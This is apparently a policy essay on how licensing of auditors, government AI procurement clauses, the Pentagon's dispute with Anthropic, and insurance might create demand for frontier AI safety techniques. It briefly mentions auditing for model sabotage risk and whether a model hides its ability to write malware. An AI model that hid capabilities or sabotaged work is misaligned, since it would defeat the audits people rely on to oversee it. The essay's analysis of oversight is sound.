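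The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules resemble a vigilance payment. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer had failed to act. This gives an IVO a strong reason to report any weakness it finds. Losing the licence would be the main penalty for poor work, because the bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct.

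However, the developer would pay the IVO. Suppose an IVO has several equally profitable clients, and one threatens to leave unless the IVO drops a finding. If the IVO refuses, it loses that client, but if it gives in, it could lose its licence and all its clients. An IVO with four clients does better financially to refuse if giving in carries more than a 25% chance of losing its licence. With two clients, the chance has to exceed 50%, and an IVO with only one client always has a financial reason to give in.

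There are too few frontier developers for every IVO to have many clients. If three IVOs shared five very large developers, they would average fewer than two clients each. Adding IVOs would lower prices and relieve a shortage, but each would have even fewer clients, and a dissatisfied developer would have more IVOs to switch to. The bill would let the government order rechecks of assessments at any time, and doing so often could reduce the pressure on IVOs to please their clients.

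### What an audit can establish

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the most thorough account of what frontier auditors would do. They define an audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims and practices, using information the public cannot see. They wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing, by that definition, did not yet exist. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models and could gain from an audit requirement.

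They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off, and some internal information | Possible, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Partial access to model internals, samples of training and testing logs, computing records, staff interviews | Expected by mid-2026 |
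| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything of concern | Needs more research |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of systems, hardware and governance, enough to detect deliberate deception | Needs more research |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. The "employee-like access" that Anthropic has since given outside evaluators may come close to AAL-2.

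Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find honest mistakes but are much less likely to catch a developer that lies. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have access similar to AAL-2, though it would work continuously, as in AAL-3. It would have to judge whether a developer controls catastrophic risk, but with that access, a determined developer could probably deceive it.

An auditor can also be right about a model but wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

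- The auditor checks the main public model and overlooks a riskier one that staff use internally.
- The developer changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so the result no longer applies.
- A model that is safe in a chat window becomes dangerous as part of an agent that takes many actions.
- The public service has good security, but the servers that store the model weights do not.

Auditors can avoid these errors only by examining the whole organisation and returning whenever something important changes. A finding may become misleading within days or weeks. The FRONTIER Act requires a new report within seven days if an IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, but the IVO first has to learn about the change.

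They recommend that governments set up an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American listed companies, and support an accreditation system. They also recommend legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, and funding for the methods that AAL-3 and AAL-4 would require. They prefer private auditors under public oversight to government inspectors, partly because governments struggle to recruit specialists and partly to avoid giving one institution too much power.

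Financial auditing is a model for AI auditing, but it also shows how audits can fail. Auditors approved false accounts at the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard before both collapsed. Accountancy by then had detailed rules and experienced staff, and AI auditing has neither yet. Evaluations under the Orange Book failed in a different way, because evaluators demanded documents that did little to make computers more secure.

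### How many assessors there are

There is no agreed count of teams that could audit a frontier developer. Most outside evaluators have only the access an ordinary customer has, and Brundage and colleagues found that developers give early or special access to only a select few. The number of private teams that have had such access is probably closer to a dozen than to a hundred.

Counts that include very different kinds of work are much larger. The British government estimated in 2024 that 524 firms in the UK supplied AI assurance and that 84 of them specialised in it. Many of these firms can check whether a recruitment tool treats applicants fairly or whether a bank keeps proper records, but few could judge whether a frontier model is hiding its ability to write malware.

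Market forecasts have the same problem. The widely quoted *AI Assurance Technology Market Report* (2024) projects annual sales of $276 billion by 2030. That figure covers many kinds of software, hardware and services that reduce AI risks, including protection against AI-assisted hacking and tools that detect fake content. Most of the buyers would be ordinary businesses that would pay to protect themselves even without an audit law.

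Legally required audits of frontier developers would be a tiny part of that total. If five very large developers each paid an IVO $20 million a year, and ten large ones each paid $2 million for a compliance audit, total sales would be $120 million, or about 0.04% of the forecast. The audit requirement is therefore unlikely to create a large industry, though it could still matter a great deal for safety.

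Qualified assessors may be harder to find than money. If continuous assessment of one developer took 20 specialists, five developers would need 100. Many people with suitable experience work for the developers, which can pay them more. Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods for staff who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. This would protect independence but worsen the shortage for the first few years. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract part of its work, so small specialist groups could contribute without assessing a whole company.

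### Who pays the assessor

Under both federal bills, the developer chooses its assessor and can also pay the assessor's fee. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay assessors. The FRONTIER Act would leave the detailed conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Commerce Department.

Some of the best evidence on this question comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even though the true figure was usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and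 the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so the payment rule may not explain the whole effect. An AI assessment is also much harder to repeat than a pollution reading, because two competent teams could reasonably disagree. But the experiment shows that developers choosing and paying their own assessors is a real danger, and that a government can reduce it. For AI, the government could charge each developer a fee and assign the assessor itself, so that developers could no longer threaten to hire a different one.

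### Whether audits change anything else

The plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because an honest audit could expose them to penalties for exceeding a legal limit. An AI developer faces no such limit in a compliance audit unless its own framework sets one. A developer that promises little can pass easily, so requiring audits could give developers more reason to keep firm commitments out of legal documents, an incentive already visible under SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would partly correct this by having the government set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. Its effect on other safety techniques would depend heavily on how demanding those requirements were.

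An IVO could recommend a particular safeguard, but the House of Representatives text would not fine a developer for rejecting the advice. Its fines cover failing to hire an IVO, denying it access and failing to respond to its reports. A developer could therefore reply that it planned to do nothing. The government would then receive an unfavourable opinion, but could suspend the model only if the risk were imminent. Later regulations might make some corrections compulsory, though the bill does not specify which.

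Without a penalty, the pressure would come mainly from publicity. In the earlier worked example, the developer would adopt the technique only if customers' and investors' reactions to a bad report would cost it at least $15 million a year.

The bill also weakens demand by defining risk reduction as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that would bring society $100 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage would pass, because the expected damage is $10 billion. A $20 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected damage, but the developer could pass without it. A stricter test would require every safeguard whose benefit to society exceeds its cost.

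Trahan's planned revision would make more difference than any change to the audits. It would let the government order specific corrective actions, or pause a model, when a developer fails to control catastrophic risk adequately. An IVO's recommendation could then lead to a legal order, so the inventor of a better safeguard could persuade an IVO that it works instead of persuading five reluctant developers to buy it.

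Even without that power, IVOs would buy some techniques, because they could lose their licences if their methods became obsolete. Brundage and colleagues suggest, for example, statistical signatures that show whether the model an auditor tested is the one customers are using, and AI tools that summarise files too sensitive for an auditor to read. An IVO could recover the cost through its fees, whereas a developer often loses money on a safeguard it buys.

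Audits by British and American public testers have found faults that developers fixed before release, according to Brundage and colleagues. But those developers had volunteered for testing, and were probably more willing to act on the results than a company that hires an assessor only because it must. The published IVO reports would allow a fairer test, because researchers could compare the corrections assessors recommended with those developers made.

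## What governments ask for when they buy AI

An agency can require a safety technique in its own contracts without waiting for an audit law. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other federal agencies buy through, has done this in detail for language models. Its standard clause has been mandatory in new contracts since 19 October 2026.

The General Services Administration (GSA) proposed its AI contract clause mainly to keep ideological bias out of the models agencies buy and to protect the government's data, not out of fear of catastrophes. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies not to buy models with "ideological biases or social agendas". That December the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, told them to revise their purchasing policies to match. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks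 Feedback* (2026), a law firm's summary, presents the clause as following through on that guidance.

GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation" from its normal rules, so it applies until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Officials may also add it to existing contracts (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, but not models that a contractor uses only internally.

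Under the clause, a contractor must:

- tell the government within seven days of identifying a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the system less accurate;
- make reasonable efforts to let agencies try a new major version for 30 days, or a minor one for 15, before it withdraws the old model;
- make best efforts to provide tools for automated tests of the live system;
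- provide a summary of the steps an AI agent recorded, including the sources it retrieved;
- report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours;
- delete government data when the contract closes, including backups and any model weights it fine-tuned for the government.

The government may run its own automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and it can suspend use of a model at any time. The clause overrides the vendor's terms of service and usage policies where they conflict.

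### How the clause changed between drafts

The first draft, which GSA released in March, went much further. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's discretionary policies, though the vendor did not have to retrain the model or alter its weights. Taken literally, the draft would have let a vendor keep refusals the model had learned in training, but required it to switch off a separate filter that blocked the same requests.

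The March draft also required vendors to disclose whether they had modified a system to comply with foreign rules, so a developer that had added a safeguard for the EU AI Act would have had to report it. The table compares some of the other terms.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract for AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, with an exception for common products such as word processors | Language models that handle government data, including those in document and productivity tools |
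| Political neutrality | Vendors must follow "unbiased AI principles", with diversity programmes named as a dogma to avoid | The principles remain, without the reference to diversity | Reasonable efforts to make factual answers accurate and objective |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Vendors must maximise their use of American-controlled models | Contractors need not pass foreign-control rules on to fully open models |
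| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's liability if the government ends the contract for cause | Reasonable decommissioning costs | Capped, and only after written notice and a chance to fix the problem | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

By June, GSA had also narrowed its licence to the purposes stated in each contract and to features that the vendor sells commercially. A vendor could therefore argue that its usual safeguards are part of the product.

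Companies still sent many objections. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, a software company that gives agencies access to other firms' models, asked GSA to withdraw the June draft. Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it did not control. Nvidia complained that the rules would apply to open-model publishers that never see government data, and Microsoft had similar concerns. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association whose members sell to the government, argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that contractors cannot guarantee a model's neutrality or disclose every step it takes. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but wanted GSA to phase in the rules.

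GSA accepted much of this. Subcontractors now take on obligations only if they handle government data. The seven-day notice and the right to run tests changed little from the March draft. Companies may have accepted these terms because they are cheap to meet.

Reactions to the final version were mostly favourable. Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, greeted the retreat from "unbiased AI principles" with "Hallelujah". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, worried that officials could use tests for "ideological content" to exclude vendors they disliked. That risk also matters for safety, because a vendor that expects political tests has less reason to trust a government's safety tests.

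### Which safety techniques the clause requires

The clause creates direct demand for records of what AI agents do, interfaces for outside testing, and secure deletion of data. These techniques help an agency notice failures or limit the damage from them. The records have an obvious limit, since the summaries are, in the clause's words, "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) explains that a vendor that cannot yet produce a summary when it wins the contract may develop the feature later on a best-efforts basis.

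The notice rule may discourage vendors from testing safeguards after every update. The seven days begin when the vendor identifies a harmful change, so a vendor that does not look for one has nothing to report. GSA could fix this by requiring a stated set of tests after each update. Agencies could also catch unreported changes by running the same tests before and after an update.

The required evaluation period seems shorter than what some developers already provide. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic gave customers 61 days' notice that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November, and recommended a replacement. If agencies could use the replacement throughout that time, they had twice as long to test it as the clause requires. An agency that buys through an intermediary has less protection, because the intermediary cannot control when a developer retires its model. The intermediary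 only has to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access to the replacement.

The March draft did not require anyone to test for dangerous abilities, hire an outside auditor, protect a developer's own model weights from theft or contain agents during testing, and none of the changes that Wiley and Will describe added such a requirement. The clause also sets no minimum standard for safeguards. A vendor has to report that it has weakened them, but it can comply with a model whose safeguards were weak from the beginning.

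The right to run tests could partly make up for these gaps, because the government can choose what to test. Under the March draft, agencies could also keep their tests secret, which would make it harder for vendors to train a model to pass them. But an agency needs skilled staff to write good tests. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that agencies' reported use of AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. It recommended that agencies start collecting and applying lessons from their purchases. Until they do, one agency may buy a model without knowing that another has already found a fault in it.

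### What state contracts contain

American states buy AI for policing, health care and schools, often on much weaker terms. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), by Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari, analysed contracts from California, Florida and Utah. About 77% of the provisions were standard legal text. Only 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3% with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability.

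These percentages probably make the contracts look worse than they are. A contract with 100 provisions might need only two or three good ones on testing, and most of the rest would cover payment, delivery and insurance. The number of contracts without any testing rights would show more clearly how many states had given up their influence.

Contract text is also little evidence of enforcement. A state may hold the right to inspect a system for ten years and never inspect it. To study enforcement, researchers would need records of how often agencies tested a system, found a violation and then withheld payment or ended the contract. No such study of AI contracts seems to exist, so enforcement, the most important part of the purchasing channel, is almost unmeasured.

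Small contracts make enforcement less likely. In a separate collection of more than 600 state AI contracts, the median value was about $1 million. If a thorough test of one system cost $200,000, few agencies would spend that much, because it would be about a fifth of the median contract's value. States can reduce the cost through cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a contract and others adopt it. They could share a test in the same way, but any mistake in the contract's terms would affect every state that adopts it.

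Kim and Kesari recommend standard contract clauses, closer review of riskier purchases, and requiring every AI vendor to provide a fact sheet to win or renew a contract. The fact sheet requirement would be the easiest to enforce because an official can see whether a sheet is missing. But as with developers' safety frameworks, a vendor could provide the document without making its product any safer.

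### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can also use their purchasing power against a developer's safeguards. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses of Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". A contractual ban on a dangerous use is a simple safety technique, and the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to give this one up. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) give the sequence:

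1. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts.
2. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.
3. On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it had nothing to do with the military.
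4. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

GSA's March draft, which appeared at about the same time, included a licence for "any lawful Government purpose". That licence would have given civilian agencies much the same freedom that Hegseth demanded for the military.

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. A federal court in California blocked the first designation on 26 March. But on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the second, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

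The courts also split in their final rulings. On 27 August the Californian court set aside the first designation as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, and called the government's supporting record "slim". On 25 September the appeals court upheld the second by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Unless a higher court changes these results, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those its contractors run, but has lost its legal basis for the wider ban.

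The Pentagon argues that Anthropic's influence over Claude could be a security risk, and the majority accepted this. Anthropic has some influence over what the model will do because it trains and updates it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, makes the broader case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that it should not keep control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on. Commanders cannot plan properly if they don't know whether a system will work when they need it.

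Anthropic replies that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude. At the hearing in May, its lawyer said the law required Hegseth to try less intrusive measures first, and that the government usually reserves the supply-risk label for companies from hostile countries, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

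A rehearing is quite possible. Morse expects the D.C. Circuit to rehear this case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The Pentagon has a reasonable worry that a vendor can change a model its forces rely on, but this would apply to any developer that updates its models, whether or not it restricted how customers used them. Advance notice of changes and a right to test each new version, terms similar to GSA's, would address much of this worry. They would not settle who decides whether the military may use a model in autonomous weapons. An agency that cannot accept a vendor's answer to that question can buy from someone else. The wider ban went much further by also penalizing the company's sales to other customers.

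The dispute makes a voluntary safeguard more expensive for every developer that sells to the American government. Anthropic lost contracts for keeping a safety technique, whereas developers in the earlier model lost them for refusing one. It kept the restrictions despite the loss, which suggests that conviction or reputation mattered more to it than this income. A developer with less money or weaker convictions might remove a similar restriction without being asked.

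### How much influence a government buyer has

Reliable figures for governments' share of frontier developers' sales are hard to find, but contract sizes give a rough upper limit. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. That would be 1% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in annual sales, and Anthropic now sells much more than that. Civilian agencies paid even less at first, because in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered them a year's use of their chatbots for $1.

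When the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation in April, it also saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

A 1% share can still change some decisions. In the earlier worked example, the $15 million profit on a contract worth $100 million a year was just enough to close the gap. If the technique delayed a major release by a week, the gap would be $155 million, and the same profit would be far too small to close it.

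A government could have more influence over developers than its current spending alone would give it. The $1 offers suggest that developers care about future government sales, and other customers may take a government contract as evidence of quality. Developers also need governments for permits, export licences and favourable laws, so they may not want to offend an important official over a small contract.

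The ban on defence contractors made the threat much larger. If contractors accounted for a tenth of a developer's $10 billion in annual sales, the ban would put $1 billion a year at risk, ten times as much as the Pentagon agreement. A government could use the same power to require a safeguard, but the Californian ruling suggests that courts may not allow it, at least when the government appears to be punishing a company for its views. Ordinary purchasing conditions carry much less legal risk, but they also put much less pressure on developers.

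### Paying more for safer systems

Governments could use this limited influence to reward safety, as Tomei and colleagues suggest. An agency could prefer systems with independent evidence of safety, or buy only those.

A preference is easier to introduce than a strict requirement but gives developers less reason to change. Suppose an agency gives a 5% price advantage to vendors that have passed an outside audit. On a $100 million contract, an audited vendor can charge up to $5 million more than a rival and still win. That would pay for a $2 million compliance audit but not for the $20 million technique. Under a strict requirement, a vendor that doesn't comply would lose the whole $15 million profit.

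Strict requirements work only if the agency is prepared to go without the product. If only two of five developers meet a requirement, they can charge more, and an agency that needs a model urgently will be tempted to grant exemptions. It could avoid this by announcing the requirement two years ahead and starting with the limited kind of audit that *Frontier AI Auditing* describes as already feasible.

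Agencies would also have to accept one another's audits. Suppose 20 agencies each sign a $5 million contract with the same developer, which makes a total profit of $15 million before paying for audits. If every agency demanded a separate $2 million audit, the developer would spend $40 million on audits and do better to withdraw. One shared audit would cost $2 million. The federal government already does this for cloud computing through a programme called FedRAMP, which reviews a service's security and lets agencies reuse the result.

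The main objection is that purchasing conditions do not affect developers that sell little or nothing to governments. Moonshot, for example, has no American federal contract to lose, and GSA's preference for American-controlled models makes it unlikely to get one. The conditions may also lead the developers that most dislike them to stop selling to governments, so that the remaining suppliers look safer while the industry as a whole changes little.

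GSA's clause applies to some developers indirectly, because a contractor has to pass the terms on to subcontractors that handle government data. The clause could therefore bind a developer whose model runs inside another company's product. But if the contractor downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the company that published the model never handles the data and takes on no duties.

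A vendor could also strengthen the version it sells to the government and leave its public chatbot unchanged. GSA's testing right covers the system as the vendor has configured it for government users, and changing a filter for one customer takes little work. Suppliers learned things from California's green public buildings that they could use for private clients, but vendors may learn nothing of that kind from a special setting for one customer.

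Purchasing conditions would therefore do more for the public if they covered the developer's whole organisation. For example, a contract that required better protection of model weights or better containment during testing would help everyone. No condition on the version of a model that agencies use would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

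## What insurers' records show about safety conditions

An insurer has more reason than a government buyer to examine a whole company, because the insurer may have to pay for an accident in any part of it. It can inspect the company before selling a policy, charge less if the company takes a precaution, make the precaution a condition of cover, or refuse to insure the company.

Suppose a business runs a chatbot that has a 1% chance each year of leading to a $10 million legal claim. A monitoring service costs $40,000 a year and halves that chance. Without insurance, the service would save the business an average of $50,000 a year in claims, so it is worth buying. With insurance at a fixed premium, the insurer gets that saving and the business has no reason to buy the service. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. The business will buy the service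 if the insurer offers a yearly premium discount of more than $40,000 for using it.

In that example, the discount only fixes a problem that insurance created. Insurance improves safety more when a company could not pay for the harm itself. A start-up with $2 million of assets can lose no more than that, so the service saves it only $10,000 a year on average. But if its customers require it to carry $10 million of cover, the insurer can offer a discount of up to $50,000, and the start-up buys the service.

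The insurer can afford this discount only if victims can win their claims. If only a quarter of claims succeed, the insurer saves $12,500 a year, and the discount it can offer is too small. The comments in Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argue that insurance probably won't work without liability. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* notes that the European Commission has dropped a proposed AI liability law. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made some developers liable for harm.

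The insurer also needs data on losses. With 2,000 similar customers, it would expect 20 claims a year without the monitoring service and 10 with it, and would see the difference within a year or two. An insurer of frontier developers would have only a handful of customers, so it would need decades of data, as would a regulator trying to count catastrophes.

Finally, the discount reflects only losses that the policy covers. If the accident could cost $1 billion, halving its chance would be worth $5 million a year to society, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $10 million would save only $50,000 a year.

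### Factories, boilers and cars

Insurers of steam boilers and factories sold inspection together with cover. One was the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which began business in 1866. Property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, which was causing a new kind of fire. Insurers came to use the laboratory's mark to decide whether to cover a product, and lawmakers later wrote the mark into law.

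In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report that factory injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, when insurers' inspectors and safety engineers were at work. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. The figure doesn't show how much insurers contributed, because machinery improved over the same years and states had already made employers pay for injuries and buy insurance to cover them.

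Car insurance offers better evidence of cause and effect. Some American drivers let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a study which found that they became 30% safer after signing up. The same article finds that pollution insurance seems to reduce rare, severe accidents such as leaks from storage tanks, but has had little benefit or made matters worse for small, frequent pollution.

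The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can act as private regulators. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a short version of their paper, points out that government regulators generally have no better information than anyone else and are not paid for performance. An insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. Sceptics reply that insurers often underprice risk to win customers, and that an insurer can also save money by helping a customer avoid blame.

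### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest modern test of these views. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market. Officials hoped that insurers would use their claims data to find the most effective security measures and reward customers for adopting them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that the market grew but did little to make computers more secure.

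Insurers mostly judged applicants by questionnaire. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone, even if some of its old accounts still needed only a password. Insurers could not measure security well, so they usually set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, and a customer that improved its security paid about the same as before.

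Competition discouraged insurers from checking customers more closely. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes pressure from brokers and customers to keep assessments light. An insurer that spends $30,000 on a thorough inspection has to recover the money through its premiums. If the customer then fixes the faults, a rival that didn't pay for the inspection can offer a cheaper policy.

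Insurers required some security measures, including encryption, firewalls and multi-factor authentication. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, Trout (2026) says insurers have come to agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, which watches individual computers for signs of an attack. Many insurers now also scan customers' systems continuously. Tech Policy Press credits insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard, but software companies and regulators were promoting it too.

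Claims data suggest that insurers enforced the requirement for multi-factor authentication badly. In the first half of 2025, 45% of new cyber claims came from remote-access systems that lacked it, according to a conference presentation described in WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2025 Cyber Insurance Premium*. Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk* reports that the researcher Daniel Woods traced about 40% to 60% of incidents to stolen passwords and missing authentication checks.

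If a tenth of insured companies lacked the measure and made 45% of the claims, they were about seven times as likely to claim as the rest. The insurers had apparently chosen a good precaution but sold policies to companies that did not use it.

It is harder to say whether insurance reduced attacks. Ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Loss ratios, the shares of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, have since returned to their earlier level. Trout takes this as a sign that insurers can price the risk overall, but it doesn't show that attacks fell, because higher premiums alone can lower the ratio. If claims stay at $70 million while premiums rise from $100 million to $200 million, the loss ratio falls from 70% to 35%.

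Insurers have sometimes made it harder to learn from attacks. After an incident, the lawyers they supply may stop investigators from writing down which protections failed, because a victim could use the report in court. Trout accepts this criticism and thinks only disclosure rules and clearer liability can solve the problem. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since both want governments to require more reporting, but Trout is much more confident that insurers would use the information well.

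### Cover for businesses that use AI

Most businesses that are insured against AI accidents did not buy their insurance for that purpose. They have "silent" cover, under older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. An airline whose chatbot promises a refund that does not exist, as Air Canada's did, might claim under an ordinary professional liability policy. The insurer has not asked about the chatbot, so it cannot reward the airline for testing it.

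Insurers have begun to close this gap by excluding AI. In 2025, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, prepared generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies. However, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) found that most insurers' wording still did not address AI. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over what the new exclusions cover.

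An exclusion should in theory make a business more careful, but only if the business knows it has lost its cover. In the chatbot example, a business without cover would again save $50,000 a year by buying the $40,000 monitoring service. In Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk data to insurers, says that many businesses don't know they have lost their cover. She also says that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. If she is right, insurers cannot simply reuse their old security questionnaires.

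Several start-ups, including AIUC, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch, are competing to price AI risk and sell policies that cover it. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurers' research group, over 90% of business leaders said they wanted cover for generative AI, and more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But on a $100,000 premium, an extra 10% is $10,000, which would not pay for much testing.

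Trout and colleagues want insurers to use tests in place of missing claims data. An insurer would hire specialists to attack a customer's AI system, measure how often it fails and set the premium accordingly. It would repeat the tests as the system changed and could require customers to meet a published standard before it sold them a policy. Such testing is more practical for a chatbot than for a nuclear reactor, since testers can make a chatbot fail thousands of times without hurting anyone. The approach would also create direct demand for evaluations and monitoring tools.

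Insurance that rewards good results on AI safety tests is mostly a plan so far. The new AI insurers have published too little about prices and claims to show whether customers with better test results pay less or have fewer accidents. The history of cyber insurance suggests that insurers will face pressure to make the tests quick and easy to pass.

Even good insurance policies for businesses might not put much pressure on frontier developers. An insurer could charge businesses less for using a safer model, which would win customers for its developer. But Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure at the model's supplier, because one failure could affect thousands of customers at once. With that exclusion, the premium would depend on how the business uses a model and hardly at all on how safely the developer built it.

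### What frontier developers hold

Frontier developers buy many of the same policies as other technology companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists the most relevant ones:

- Technology errors and omissions cover may pay if an AI agent gives wrong information, creates faulty code or makes a bad transaction.
- General liability cover may pay if a product that contains the developer's model injures someone or damages property.
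- Some cyber policies may pay if the model creates a security weakness or makes a data breach worse.

Large customers practically require developers to hold general liability and cyber cover before signing a contract. These policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for each claim, even if one mistake leads to many lawsuits. The cover therefore leaves out much of the harm that safety laws for frontier developers are meant to prevent.

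The total insurance cover that OpenAI and Anthropic hold is hard to establish, but Trout wrote in January 2026 that neither could buy enough, because insurers were unwilling to take on the multibillion-dollar lawsuits the two companies faced. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic said in its stock market filing that its insurance did not pay the whole of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and warned that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover.

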